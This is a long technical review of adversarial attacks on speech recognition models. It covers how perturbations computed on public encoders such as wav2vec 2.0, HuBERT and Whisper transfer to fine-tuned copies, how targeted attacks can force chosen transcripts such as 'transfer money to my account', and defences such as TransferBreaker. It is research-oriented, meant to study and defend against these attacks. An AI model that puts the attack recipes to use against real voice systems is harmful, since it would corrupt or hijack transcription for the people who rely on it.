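When the cap applies to each sample separately, the best small perturbation is ε · sign(g_b). How well it transfers depends on how often g_b and g_t agree in sign, weighted by the magnitude of g_t at each sample. If they agree on samples that carry 80% of the total magnitude of g_t, those samples contribute 80% of the white-box effect and the others subtract 20%, leaving 60%.

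These formulas describe a single small step from the clean recording, but real attacks take dozens of steps. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) compared the gradients of many pairs of image models during an attack and found that they could increasingly diverge after some initial steps. Measuring the angle between the public model's gradient and its fine-tuned copy's only at the clean recording may therefore overestimate how well an attack transfers.

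Some evidence also suggests that the weak directions persist after fine-tuning. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) compared the features of pretrained image transformers with those of their fine-tuned versions and found them more similar on adversarial images than on clean ones. They were also more similar when fine-tuning used parameter-efficient methods, which train only a small number of weights.

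### The first tests on speech models

Olivier and Raj provided the first evidence that these attacks reach fine-tuned speech models in 2022. They tried their displacement attack on seven recognisers, two of which were fine-tuned from wav2vec 2.0 Base, the encoder they attacked. The table gives the WER of all seven on the clean test recordings of LibriSpeech.

| Recogniser | No attack | 30 dB | 20 dB |
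|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, fine-tuned on 960 hours | 3.5% | 48.8% | 96.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, fine-tuned on 100 hours | 6.3% | 28.6% | 82.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, fine-tuned on 960 hours | 2.9% | 3.4% | 9.95% |
| Four recognisers without self-supervised pretraining | 4.1–6.2% | 4.1–7.9% | 8.4–23.5% |

At 20 dB the two fine-tuned copies were useless, while wav2vec 2.0 Large still got about nine words in ten right. Large was trained by the same method as Base but started from different random weights. The perturbation harmed it no more than it harmed some recognisers unrelated to wav2vec 2.0. Olivier and Raj did not include plain noise of the same strength for comparison, so part of the damage to these other models at 20 dB may come from loudness alone.

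The copy fine-tuned on 960 hours does worse than the one fine-tuned on 100, which is surprising because more training should move a model further from its base. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that a larger labelled dataset reduces the inherited weakness.

Olivier and Raj also computed ordinary attacks on one recogniser and tested them on another. The untargeted attack had an SNR of 25 dB. In the last column, a lower figure means a more successful attack.

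| Computed on | Tested on | Untargeted: WER against the correct transcript | Targeted: WER against the attacker's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 960 hours | Base, 100 hours | 80.0% | 48.2% |
| Base, 100 hours | Base, 960 hours | 84.4% | 61.1% |
| Base, 960 hours | Large | 45.9% | 91.4% |
| Large | Base, 960 hours | 37.5% | 62.7% |
| Recurrent encoder with CTC | Same encoder with a text decoder | 121% | 85.8% |

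The first two rows cover siblings, which are models with the same base. An attacker who fine-tunes their own copy of the public encoder can ruin the output of someone else's fine-tuned copy. The targeted attack transfers only partly. It produced the exact target sentence for all 100 recordings tried on the model it was computed on, but got very roughly half of the words right on the sibling. An attacker with that result is still some way from controlling what the system does.

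### Shared weights and shared training

Two models can resemble each other because one inherited the other's weights, or because different people trained them by the same method. A developer can avoid an inherited weakness by choosing a different base model, but a weakness that comes from the training method would appear in any encoder trained that way.

The last row of the table tests the effect of shared weights without self-supervised pretraining. Olivier and Raj took the encoder out of a supervised recogniser and used it with a CTC output, so both models contain the same encoder. The untargeted attack transfers between them at full strength, but the targeted attack almost completely fails. Shared weights are therefore enough for an attack to corrupt the other model's transcript, but not to make it output a transcript the attacker chose.

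The two rows with Large show that transfer doesn't require shared weights either. An untargeted attack transfers between Base and Large but is weaker, and the targeted attack partly transfers in one direction. The limited transfer between wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT in *Hearing the Unspoken* is consistent with this. Olivier and colleagues later devoted a study to targeted transfer between separately pretrained models.

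Large resists the displacement attack at 20 dB but not the untargeted attack at 25 dB, although the untargeted attack is fainter. This is likely because the untargeted attack is designed to corrupt the transcript. Base and Large learned to transcribe the same 960 hours of speech, so their transcription losses may depend on similar features of the audio. The displacement attack uses the directions to which one particular encoder is most sensitive, and a separately trained encoder is less likely to share them.

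The comparison between the copies of Base and Large doesn't isolate the effect of shared weights, because Large is also a bigger network. A cleaner test would use a second Base encoder, pretrained in the same way from different random weights. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, ran a test closer to this one on small image classifiers of identical design. They trained a source model on one collection of handwritten digits and a target model on another, then attacked the target with perturbations computed on the source, using only images that the target had classified correctly.

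- A target trained from scratch kept more than 80% accuracy.
- A target that shared a common ancestor with the source, like the siblings above, kept 70.6%.
- A target fine-tuned from the source itself kept 17.5%.

Among models with the same architecture, the transferred attack did far more damage when the source and target started from the same weights. The effect also grew when the source images looked more like the target's.

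The same fine-tuned models were more robust than models trained from scratch when Zhang and colleagues attacked them directly. On one pair of datasets, fine-tuning raised accuracy under white-box attack from 50.9% to 85.0%. However, they used a weak, one-step attack. In one case, the copy did worse under the source's perturbations than under those computed from its own gradients. An attacker with full access could have used the source's perturbations too, so the direct attack hadn't found the worst case. Still, fine-tuning can seem to help against an attacker who targets the copy directly while exposing it to one who works from the public model.

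### TransferBreaker's test on current recognisers

The recognisers of 2022 were small and worked only in English. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested whether attacks carry over to fine-tuned copies of four larger public models: wav2vec 2.0 Large XLSR (53 languages), MMS-1B (more than 1,000 languages), Whisper Medium and Whisper Large v3 Turbo. They made twelve private models by fine-tuning each public model separately on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, using about 30 hours of volunteers' recordings per language.

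The attacker has only the base model and can't query the private models. For each recording, the attacker runs 50 rounds of projected gradient descent to raise the base model's loss on the correct transcript. The SNR is at least 27 dB, so the perturbation's amplitude is at most 4.5% of the speech's. The table gives the private models' WER with and without the attack.

| Base model | Polish | Portuguese | Arabic |
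|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Large XLSR | 12.2% → 86.2% | 19.8% → 109.9% | 22.9% → 105.1% |
| MMS-1B | 8.9% → 84.0% | 14.2% → 97.9% | 24.7% → 97.3% |
| Whisper Medium | 9.6% → 86.7% | 12.5% → 83.6% | 24.7% → 110.0% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 9.6% → 68.4% | 12.6% → 75.8% | 24.9% → 106.1% |

The average word error rate (WER) rises from 16.4% to 92.6%. Fine-tuned copies of Whisper also fail, so fine-tuned models in general risk inheriting the public model's vulnerability, not just those built on self-supervised encoders.

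Word error rates near 100% exaggerate the damage to the CTC models. In one Polish example, "zbiory byty obfite" came out as "z biory ble o bfte". This counts as three wrong words and two inserted ones, a word error rate of 167%, although only about a third of the characters are wrong. Across all twelve private models, the average character error rate rose from 4.3% to 48.3%, which is still high enough to make the transcripts worthless.

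Nafez and colleagues describe the transferred attack as close to white-box strength, but they give white-box results only for models with a defence, so the claim lacks a direct comparison on ordinary fine-tuned models. The average WER is higher on the base models, at 136%, so fine-tuning removes some of the attack's effect. It removes least for XLSR when measured by character error rate, which is less distorted by insertions. Averaged over the three languages, this rate is 61.5% on the XLSR base models and 52.9% on their fine-tuned copies, compared with 85.0% and 49.1% for Whisper Medium.

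The attacker in this experiment had the advantage of a public model for the same task and language as the private one. The XLSR base model had a WER of 18.8% in Polish before Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned it, so it must already have been a recogniser, since a purely self-supervised XLSR encoder can't output text. The attacker could therefore attack the transcript directly. Someone with only a pretrained encoder would have to fall back on displacement or train a recogniser first.

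The perturbations sound like a steady hiss. The perturbed speech scores 0.97 on an automatic 0-to-1 measure of intelligibility. The hiss may still be faintly audible in the pauses between words, but Nafez and colleagues did not test this with listeners.

### More fine-tuning data barely helps

Nafez and colleagues found that fine-tuning on more than 30 hours of speech gave the private model little extra protection. They fine-tuned XLSR and Whisper Medium on 1,000 hours of speech from the Polish parliament in a single pass, testing each model after 30 hours and then every 100 hours. WER on clean speech improved steadily, but WER under attack fell by only 4 or 5 points over the whole run and ended at about 82%.

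They conclude that the vulnerability is fundamental and not the result of too little data. The evidence is good for fine-tuning of this kind, and it agrees with the earlier comparison between 100 and 960 hours. But how far a model moves from the base model also depends on the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and how different the new task is. A speaker identifier trained from XLSR at a high learning rate might end up much further away, and this experiment doesn't cover that case.

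### A defence aimed at the base model

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer computes perturbations during training and teaches the model to transcribe the perturbed recordings correctly. In the standard version the perturbations come from the current model's own gradients. To a first approximation, training then minimises

L_t(x) + ε ‖g_t‖_q

where the norm ‖·‖_q depends on how the attacker's budget is defined. The second term penalises sensitivity in every direction. Nafez and colleagues argue that this is more than the developer needs, because an attacker who has only the base model will use only the perturbations that the base model suggests. Their first change is to compute the training perturbations on the frozen base model. The objective becomes approximately

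L_t(x) + ε u_b · g_t

where u_b is the direction of the base model's best perturbation. The second term is the part of the copy's gradient that points in the attacker's direction, so training directly reduces the alignment that makes the attack transfer.

The second change acts on the representations. Let h_b(x) be the base model's encoder output for the clean recording and h_t(x + δ) the private model's output for the perturbed one. TransferBreaker adds the penalty

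(1/d) ‖h_t(x + δ) − h_b(x)‖₂²

where d is the number of values compared. This is roughly the displacement attack in reverse, since it holds the representation in place while the attacker tries to move it. The base model supplies a fixed point of reference. If both outputs could change freely, training could satisfy the penalty by mapping every recording to the same representation. Nafez and colleagues also tried the private model's own clean representation as the reference, blocking the updates that would allow this collapse. It helped, but less.

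The third change mixes the gradients of the two models. TransferBreaker computes some training perturbations over ten rounds, raising the weight on the private model's gradient from 5% to 50% and giving the rest to the base model's gradient. These perturbations have to work on both models, so they are more likely to resemble those an attacker could find on another copy. Each update uses either a mixed perturbation or one from the base model alone, chosen at random.

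These are the average results over the twelve private models:

| Type of fine-tuning | WER on clean speech | WER under attack from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial training | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

The attack now adds about 9 points to the WER instead of 76. Stronger attacks designed to transfer well did little more damage, and the best of them raised the WER of the defended Polish XLSR model from 24.8% to 26.3%.

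The defence raises WER on clean speech by an average of 2.5 points, but by 4.1 for XLSR and only 1.2 for Whisper Turbo. Fine-tuning had lowered XLSR's average clean WER from 27.9% to 18.3%, and the defence raises it back to 22.4%. This undoes about two-fifths of the improvement from fine-tuning, which is a large loss if attacks are rare. The defence does better on poor recordings. With background chatter at 15 dB, the defended Polish XLSR model has a WER of 20.7%, against 22.6% for the ordinary one.

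Cleaning the audio before transcription worked less well. Nafez and colleagues tested this on Whisper Medium in Portuguese, and the word error rate (WER) under attack was still 62.5% with a speech denoiser and 54.4% with a diffusion model. The diffusion model also more than doubled the WER on clean speech.

TransferBreaker takes about thirteen times as long per pass over the data as ordinary fine-tuning of XLSR, and each developer has to run it separately. Mousavi and colleagues instead harden the encoder once, before anyone chooses a task.

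### When the attacker knows the defence

An attacker who knows how the developer trained the private model can train a surrogate the same way. Nafez and colleagues simulated this by applying TransferBreaker to the same base model, with audiobook recordings in place of the developer's data. The surrogate therefore shares both a base model and a defence with the private model. The attacker then computes perturbations on the surrogate and sends them to the private model.

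The results for XLSR in Polish show what each part of the defence contributes:

| Training | Clean WER | Attack from the base model | Attack from the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model perturbations only | 15.9% | 24.0% | 54.2% |
| With the representation penalty | 16.1% | 22.5% | 53.2% |
| With mixed gradients | 16.4% | 26.5% | 42.5% |
| With both (TransferBreaker) | 16.8% | 24.8% | 40.7% |

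Training on perturbations computed from the public base model blocks the attack directions found with that model, but an attacker can find others with a surrogate. Training with mixed gradients defends considerably better against surrogate attacks and slightly worse against base-model attacks. Even with the full defence, attacks raise the word error rate to 40.7%, more than twice the rate on clean speech.

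The attack gets stronger as the attacker learns more about the private model. The WER rose to 45.2% when Nafez and colleagues trained the surrogate on the developer's own data and changed only the random seed, and to 54.5% when they used the private model's weights. Two models that differ only in their random seed thus share most, but not all, of their weak directions.

TransferBreaker's advantage over standard adversarial training mostly disappears against these better-informed attackers. Under the surrogate attack, the average WER across Polish and Portuguese is 43.1% for TransferBreaker and 45.0% for standard adversarial training. This 1.9-point difference may not mean much, because Nafez and colleagues considered repeated training runs too expensive and give no error bars. Under white-box attack, the two methods are within 0.6 points of each other in every case tested. The study did not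 test targeted attacks.

The specialised defence reliably stops an attacker who uses the public model as it is. A stronger attacker can train a surrogate with the defence applied, which takes only about seven hours on a single consumer graphics card for an XLSR model and 30 hours of audio.

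## Forcing a chosen transcript on a separately trained model

An attacker who has neither a recogniser's weights nor those of its base model has to compute the perturbation on a separately trained proxy to make the recogniser output a chosen sentence. Studies of older recognisers suggested that this was practically impossible, but Olivier and colleagues found that it often partly works when the proxy and the target both use self-supervised encoders.

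### Why targeted transfer seemed infeasible

Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on speech systems, gave the attacker almost every advantage by training nine copies of DeepSpeech, an older recogniser with recurrent layers, on LibriSpeech and varying only the random seed. They took 98 recordings that all the copies transcribed correctly and perturbed them to be transcribed as sentences such as "open the door" or "transfer money to my account".

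This gave 17,243 perturbed recordings that worked on the copy they were computed on. None produced the chosen sentence on any other copy, and the sentence wasn't among the other copies' ten most likely transcripts. Projected gradient descent gave another 239,968, and none of those transferred either. Reusing the same random seed made no difference, because calculations on graphics cards vary enough from run to run to produce a different model.

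The totals make the evidence look larger than it is, because all these recordings are variants of the same 98. An attack counted as successful only if the transcript matched the chosen sentence exactly.

When the target sentence was the model's second-ranked transcript of the recording, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb", the attack transferred in 6.5% of cases with faint perturbations and 40% with stronger ones. For third-ranked transcripts, the rates fell to 3% and 31%. Transfer therefore seems to get harder as the target differs more from what the speaker said.

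*SoK* also mentions an earlier attack, CommanderSong, that succeeded with sentences the attacker chose. It was computed on the open-source recogniser Kaldi and worked to a limited extent on a commercial system from the Chinese company iFlytek, but not on DeepSpeech. The suggested explanation is that iFlytek had fine-tuned its system from the same Kaldi model. If so, the attack worked because the system had inherited Kaldi's weights, and it did not transfer between separately trained models.

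In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) investigated why transfer is limited. On DeepSpeech, the transfer rate stayed at zero whichever part of the recogniser they changed, so they built a much smaller recogniser, with about 250,000 weights, for the spoken digits one to nine. Between copies of this model, 42% of targeted attacks transferred. They then changed one part of the smaller model at a time.

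| Change to the small recogniser | Targeted attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Learned layers replace the hand-designed acoustic features | 60% |
| A convolutional layer replaces the recurrent one | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording replaces a sequence of characters | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four digits per recording instead of one | 4% |

The fall to 4% is close to the roughly 3% (0.42⁴) expected if each digit transferred independently. At the same rate per word, a 15-word sentence would transfer about twice in a million attempts. Abdullah and colleagues concluded that real recognisers would probably stay safe from such attacks, because a useful recogniser must have a large vocabulary and produce long outputs.

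That prediction didn't account for how much recognisers were changing. Encoders such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT take the waveform directly and use a transformer, so they lack two of the things that reduced transfer in the small model, hand-designed features and recurrent layers. The prediction also depends heavily on the per-word transfer rate. If that rate were 90% instead of 42%, and words still transferred independently, a 15-word sentence would transfer in full about one time in five.

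### Making a perturbation that doesn't depend on one proxy

Olivier and colleagues tested the prediction on self-supervised models by applying the targeted attack described earlier to 85 LibriSpeech utterances, with an average SNR of about 30 dB. Hadi Abdullah, the lead author of both negative studies, later joined them as a co-author.

The main difficulty is that the perturbation overfits to the proxy model. A five-second recording has 80,000 samples the attacker can adjust, so a great many perturbations will produce the same short sentence. Most of them probably exploit quirks of the proxy's weights that a separately trained model won't share. More rounds of optimisation can therefore improve the attack on the proxy without improving it on other models, and may even make it worse on them.

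Olivier and colleagues dealt with this partly by attacking two proxies together, one built on wav2vec 2.0 and one on HuBERT. A perturbation that exploits a peculiarity of one model gains nothing on the other. They also left dropout switched on. Dropout sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero on each pass. Developers normally use it during training, to keep the network from relying too much on any one value, and switch it off afterwards. With dropout on, the attacker faces a slightly different network in every round. Apart from constant factors, the attack in effect solves

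minimise E_m[ L(f₁ᵐ(x + δ), y_t) + L(f₂ᵐ(x + δ), y_t) ] + c‖δ‖₂², subject to ‖δ‖∞ < ε

where f₁ and f₂ are the two proxies, m is the random choice of values to drop, and E_m is the average over those choices.

If dropout removes each internal value with a probability of 10%, a perturbation that works through a single value will fail in 10% of rounds. A perturbation that works through ten values, but needs only five of them, will fail about once in 7,000 rounds. Minimising the average loss favours the second kind, which is also more likely to keep working despite the larger differences between two separately trained models. Jin and colleagues tied their perturbations to the representations of real speech to address the same problem.

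Olivier and colleagues used a third recogniser, built on data2vec, to decide when to stop optimising. It serves the same purpose as a validation set in ordinary training, where developers stop once performance on held-out data no longer improves. The attacker needs nothing from the target model, not even a transcript.

### Counting the attacker's words

Targeted success is again one minus the WER against the attacker's sentence, with a floor of zero. Suppose the attacker wants "transfer money to my account" and the recogniser outputs "transfer the money to my count". The output has one insertion and one substitution against five target words, so the WER is 40% and the success rate is 60%.

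Under the exact-match rule in *SoK*, this would count as a failure. The zeros reported in 2020 therefore can't be compared directly with the percentages reported in 2022, and part of the apparent jump comes from the looser measure used in 2022.

An average of 80% could even mean that no attack fully worked, if every transcript was a five-word sentence with one word wrong. One wrong word may be enough to make a voice assistant ignore an attacker's command or do something else.

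An unrelated transcript can share words with the target by coincidence, especially short common ones. A five-word output that shares only the word "to" with the target, in the same position, scores 20%. An average score of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence that the attacker controls the transcript.

### Results on models the attacker never used

The table gives the success rates that Olivier and colleagues found on recognisers they had not used to build the attack. It therefore leaves out the two proxies and the model they used to decide when to stop.

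| Recognisers | Share of the attacker's words matched |
|---|---|
| Six models pretrained on LibriSpeech or on Libri-Light, a larger audiobook collection | 50–81% |
| WavLM Base | about 20% |
| A model pretrained on Common Voice | about 20% |
| Models without self-supervised pretraining | 6–8% |

On the first group, the attack gets between half and four-fifths of the attacker's words right, with noise at about 3% of the speech's amplitude. This is far more than expected from the experiments on DeepSpeech. Neither a more generous measure nor the improved attack can fully explain the difference, because the same measure applies to the last row of the table and Olivier and colleagues tried the same perturbations on every model.

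However, the last row doesn't show that recognisers without self-supervised pretraining are generally safe from targeted transfer. Both proxies were self-supervised, and an attacker targeting a model without that pretraining would more sensibly choose a proxy that resembled it. Testing whether the pretraining itself causes the transfer would require a separate experiment.

The two results near 20% show that self-supervised pretraining alone doesn't guarantee a high success rate. Volunteers record Common Voice's short clips on their own equipment, so the model in that row was trained on speech quite different from the proxies' training speech. This difference can't explain the WavLM result, because WavLM was trained on audiobooks, as the proxies were. WavLM's training also included added noise and second speakers, and learning to handle these might make it less affected by a perturbation,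 but it differs from the other models in other ways too.

With 85 recordings, small differences between models mean little. Each recording's score lies between 0 and 1, so the standard deviation is at most about 0.5, and the standard error of the average is at most 0.5/√85, or 5.4 points. The uncertainty in each average, taken as two standard errors, could be as much as 11 points either way. That is small compared with the gap between 81% and 7%, but large enough to make any precise ranking within the first group unreliable.

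Part of the success comes from the language models that recognisers use to choose plausible transcripts. Without a language model, the range for the first group falls from 50–81% to about 40–64%. A likely reason is that an imperfectly transferred perturbation produces misspelt versions of the attacker's words, which the language model then corrects as it would any other recognition error. It can do this because the chosen sentence is ordinary English.

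Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2023) presented the work again at a workshop as *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations Between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models*. The main figure is still up to 80% at 30 dB, but some claims are more cautious. They call the noise "relatively low-level" instead of "low-level", and self-supervised learning "a major cause" of the transfer instead of "the main cause". They also describe self-supervised recognisers as "uniquely affected" by transfer, which seems too broad given the result for WavLM, one of the models they name.

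### Attacking speech before the speaker says it

The 2022 attack requires the whole recording, so it can't be used while someone is still talking. *Hearing the Unspoken*, by Xie and colleagues, describes an attack that works on live speech. That attack is untargeted, so it provides evidence about transfer between the same families of encoders but not about control of the transcript.

The attacker listens to the first one to four seconds of speech, then perturbs a three-second stretch that the speaker hasn't reached yet. A recogniser transcribes the speech so far, and a language model, Llama 3 8B, predicts up to 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) of what comes next. A small generator network takes the opening audio, the transcript and the predicted text, and outputs the perturbation in a single pass. Xie and colleagues trained this generator in advance to raise the CTC loss of a wav2vec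 2.0 Large recogniser. The SNR within the three-second stretch is 20 dB, so the perturbation has a tenth of the speech's amplitude.

At its strongest, the attack raises the WER on LibriSpeech from 2% to 35.6%. Random noise of the same strength changes the WER by no more than 0.2 points. The WER covers the whole recording, including the unperturbed parts, so the error rate within the three perturbed seconds is higher than 35.6%.

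The 35.6% figure assumes that the perturbation starts the moment the attacker stops listening. The full process took between 0.56 and 0.73 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, almost all of it for the language model. Xie and colleagues also tested delays of half a second and one second. With a one-second delay, which is long enough for the full process, the WER averages 17.0% over the four lengths of opening audio. A version of the generator that receives no text doesn't need the language model, so it can respond almost immediately, and it averages 15.6% with no delay. The language model therefore adds much less when its running time is counted than the comparison with no delay suggests.

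The benefit may not come from predicting the words correctly. When the generator received the recogniser's own transcript of the next three seconds instead of a prediction, the best result was 23.5%, well below 35.6%. Xie and colleagues conclude that the generator benefits from having text, but that the text doesn't need to match what the speaker says. Another possibility is that training is unstable. With one second of opening audio, the WER falls from 35.6% with no delay to 16.3% at half a second, then rises to 18.9% at one second, although a longer delay should only make the task harder. Xie and colleagues trained with a fixed random seed, so their results don't show how much the WER varies between runs.

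Xie and colleagues also compared their generator with projected gradient descent, which had the whole recording and its correct transcript. It reached a WER of only 17.0% at most, and they present the generator's higher score as evidence of how much the extra text helps. But the gradient attack had the same three seconds and the same noise limit, so it could have produced any perturbation that the generator did, and a well-run gradient attack should do at least as well. It ran for just 40 rounds, compared with 1,000 or 10,000 in the targeted attacks of 2022, and clearly stopped short of the worst case. The generator therefore beat a weak gradient attack, which is little evidence of how much damage a 20 dB perturbation can do.

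All these experiments used recordings with the perturbation added digitally. A real attacker would have to play it through a loudspeaker, and the room and microphone would change it. *SoK* notes that attacks that work on audio files often fail when played aloud, and Xie and colleagues leave this problem to later work.

### Which encoder makes the better proxy

In the 2022 experiments, HuBERT Large was the best single proxy for targeted attacks, but in 2026 wav2vec 2.0 was the better proxy of the two. A generator trained on wav2vec 2.0 Large raised HuBERT Large's WER to as much as 19.1%, while one trained on HuBERT raised wav2vec 2.0's to no more than 12.0%. Xie and colleagues advise developers to expect a broader threat from perturbations computed on wav2vec 2.0, even if their system uses HuBERT.

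The detailed results support this advice less than the maximum figures do. The table shows the average WER across the four lengths of opening audio for each delay.

| Delay | Trained on wav2vec 2.0, tested on wav2vec 2.0 | Trained on wav2vec 2.0, tested on HuBERT | Trained on HuBERT, tested on HuBERT | Trained on HuBERT, tested on wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 14.7% | 19.0% | 7.5% |
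| 0.5 seconds | 19.2% | 10.1% | 20.6% | 9.5% |
| 1 second | 17.0% | 9.1% | 18.1% | 8.2% |

Nearly all the difference between the two directions comes from the attacks without a delay. In those attacks, the generators trained on wav2vec 2.0 were also much stronger against their own model, so they had a larger effect to transfer. With a delay, the generators trained on HuBERT were slightly stronger against their own model, and the gap in transfer almost disappeared. Across the twelve settings, wav2vec 2.0 was the better proxy in eight and HuBERT in four. If the two were equally good and the settings independent, wav2vec 2.0 would be the better proxy in at least eight settings about 19% of the time.

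The two rankings may both be correct, because the two attacks depend on different properties of the proxy. To force a chosen sentence, the perturbation has to make the target output particular letters in a particular order, so the proxy and the target must connect similar features of the sound with the same letters. An untargeted attack only has to disturb something that the target relies on. Xie and colleagues also tested a single fixed perturbation, computed on wav2vec 2.0 and added to every recording. It raised HuBERT's WER from 2% on clean speech to 8.5% on average, compared with 11.3% for the generator, so it caused about 70% of the generator's increase. Much of the transfer measured in 2026 therefore doesn't depend on what the speaker says, whereas a fixed perturbation couldn't force a different chosen sentence for each recording.

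The noise levels differ as well. A 20 dB perturbation has ten times the energy of a 30 dB one, and the best proxy for faint perturbations may not be the best for strong ones. The method could matter too. Olivier and colleagues optimised each perturbation separately, on audio they already had, with dropout on. Xie and colleagues' generator has to learn a general rule from thousands of training recordings and apply it to speech it hasn't yet received. An encoder may make such a rule easier to learn without being more similar to other encoders.

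The choice of target models could also affect the ranking. Olivier and colleagues tested their proxies on a range of models, whereas Xie and colleagues compared only wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, using each as the proxy for attacking the other. The attacker's goal can't alone explain every difference, because Wu and colleagues' 2021 displacement attack was also untargeted, and HuBERT was the better proxy for speech recognition there. Running both kinds of attack on the same pair of models, at the same SNR and with several random seeds, would show whether either encoder is the better proxy.

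## Does self-supervised pretraining cause the transfer?

Olivier and colleagues attribute the transfer of targeted attacks to self-supervised pretraining. Their evidence is an experiment that removes the pretraining from one architecture. It shows fairly convincingly that pretraining makes a recogniser more vulnerable to attacks computed on other pretrained models, but it is much less convincing about what makes a model a good proxy for computing attacks. It also doesn't test their explanation for the transfer, which is a hypothesis about what pretrained models learn.

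### The argument from shared features

The hypothesis builds on a 2019 study of image classifiers by Ilyas and colleagues, in which a feature is a pattern in the data that helps a model predict the right answer. Some useful patterns are so faint that a small perturbation can create or erase them. If two models rely on the same faint patterns, a perturbation that fools one can also fool the other. Olivier and colleagues apply this idea to speech in four steps:

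1. The more precisely an attacker specifies the output, the more features the perturbation has to change, and the more of them the proxy and the target must share.
2. Learning to transcribe leaves open which features a model uses, so two recognisers trained from scratch may share few of them.
3. Predicting hidden parts of the audio requires many more features, so separately pretrained models learn largely the same ones.
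4. Precisely targeted attacks should therefore transfer between pretrained models but not between recognisers trained from scratch.

A targeted attack on a ten-class image classifier forces one of ten possible outputs. Olivier and colleagues estimate that there are about 10²⁶ sequences of five English words, so an attack that forces a speech recognizer to output one particular sentence is far more precise.

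A modest increase in the overlap between two models' features could make a precise attack practical while making much less difference to an imprecise one. Suppose an attack depends on 50 features and fails if the target model lacks any of them. If the target has each feature with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, the attack transfers about 0.5% of the time. At 99%, it transfers about 60% of the time. For an attack that depends on only five features, the same change raises the transfer rate from 59% to 95%.

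The claim about transcription depends on speech being redundant. People can follow a recording after a filter has removed most of its frequencies, so a recogniser could learn to use low frequencies, high frequencies or a mix. Olivier and colleagues argue that a pretrained model has fewer such options because it has to predict the audio itself and not just the words.

### One architecture with and without pretraining

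To isolate the effect of pretraining, Olivier and colleagues compared wav2vec 2.0 models pretrained on 60,000 hours of audio, models pretrained on 960 hours, and models with no pretraining. They then trained all of them to transcribe the same 960 hours of LibriSpeech. Each model served as both a proxy and a target. The attack was simpler than in their main experiment, with one proxy at a time and 1,000 rounds of optimisation.

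The table gives the success rates by character. The hours in the labels refer to pretraining, and a dash marks a model attacked with its own perturbations. Each column is a proxy, as the original table's header and the accompanying discussion show, although its caption says that each row is.

| Target | Proxy: Base, 960 hours | Proxy: Large, 960 hours | Proxy: Large, 60,000 hours | Proxy: Base, none | Proxy: Large, none |
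|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 960 hours | – | 47.1% | 44.7% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Large, 960 hours | 44.6% | – | 37.3% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| Large, 60,000 hours | 29.2% | 25.2% | – | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Base, none | 7.8% | 11.2% | 7.2% | – | 19.1% |
| Large, none | 8.1% | 11.2% | 7.5% | 22.9% | – |

Perturbations computed on one pretrained model score 25–47% on the other pretrained models, but only 7–11% on models trained from scratch. Perturbations computed on the models trained from scratch score just 2–3% on the pretrained models, even though they score over 99% on the models they were computed on.

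These percentages measure character-level success, which is one minus the character error rate against the attacker's sentence. Some letters and spaces match by chance even between unrelated English sentences. Olivier and colleagues found that the character error rate between random sentences averages 80–85%, equivalent to a success rate of 15–20%, so they treat only scores above 20% as partial successes.

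The scores far below 15% probably reflect differences in length. The recordings last up to 14 seconds, enough for nearly 200 characters, while the longest target sentence has 116. If a recogniser ignores the attack and correctly transcribes a 14-second recording, its output can be about 80 characters longer than even the longest target, and every extra character counts as an error. The scores of 2–3% therefore suggest that the pretrained models kept transcribing the speaker.

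Scores of 25–47% are above chance, but the transcripts are still badly garbled versions of the attacker's sentence. The same attacks between the three pretrained models scored only 0–11% when measured by words. The much higher word-level rates in the main experiment came from a stronger attack on two proxies, helped by language models. The ablation therefore shows how pretraining affects partial targeted transfer, not how often an attacker gets a usable sentence.

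### The scratch-trained models are worse recognisers

The two models without pretraining have a WER of 11.3% (Base) and 9.1% (Large) on clean speech, compared with 2–4% for the pretrained models in the table. Olivier and colleagues had no published recipe for training them, so they trained them from scratch with the fine-tuning settings. They acknowledge that these error rates are too high, since Baevski and colleagues had reached 3.0% with a Large model trained from scratch. Abdullah and colleagues list accuracy among eleven factors that earlier studies, nearly all of image classifiers, had linked to transfer. Low accuracy might therefore explain the poor transfer just as well as the lack of pretraining does.

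Olivier and colleagues respond by adding pretrained Base models fine-tuned on only 10 hours or 1 hour of transcribed speech. These models have WERs of 11.1% and 24.5%, respectively, so they transcribe no better than the scratch-trained models.

This answers the objection well for target models. Perturbations computed on the two pretrained Large models score about 43% on the 10-hour model, but only 7% and 11% on the scratch-trained Base model, which has almost the same WER as the 10-hour model. They score 37% and 41% even on the 1-hour model, by far the least accurate of the group, so low accuracy doesn't protect a pretrained model from transferred attacks.

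That answer does not hold for proxies. The next table shows the results of using Base models with different amounts of transcribed training data as proxies against the two pretrained Large models, including a 100-hour model from the full results.

| Base model used as the proxy | WER on clean speech | Success on Large, 960 hours | Success on Large, 60,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, 960 hours transcribed | 3.4% | 44.6% | 29.2% |
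| Pretrained, 100 hours transcribed | 6.2% | 20.4% | 11.1% |
| Pretrained, 10 hours transcribed | 11.1% | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| Pretrained, 1 hour transcribed | 24.5% | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Not pretrained, 960 hours transcribed | 11.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The first four proxies all come from the same pretrained encoder, so only fine-tuning can explain why their success on the 960-hour Large model ranges from 8.3% to 44.6%. The pretrained 10-hour proxy does better than the scratch-trained one at almost equal WER, but both score below chance, so the comparison provides little evidence about controlling the transcript.

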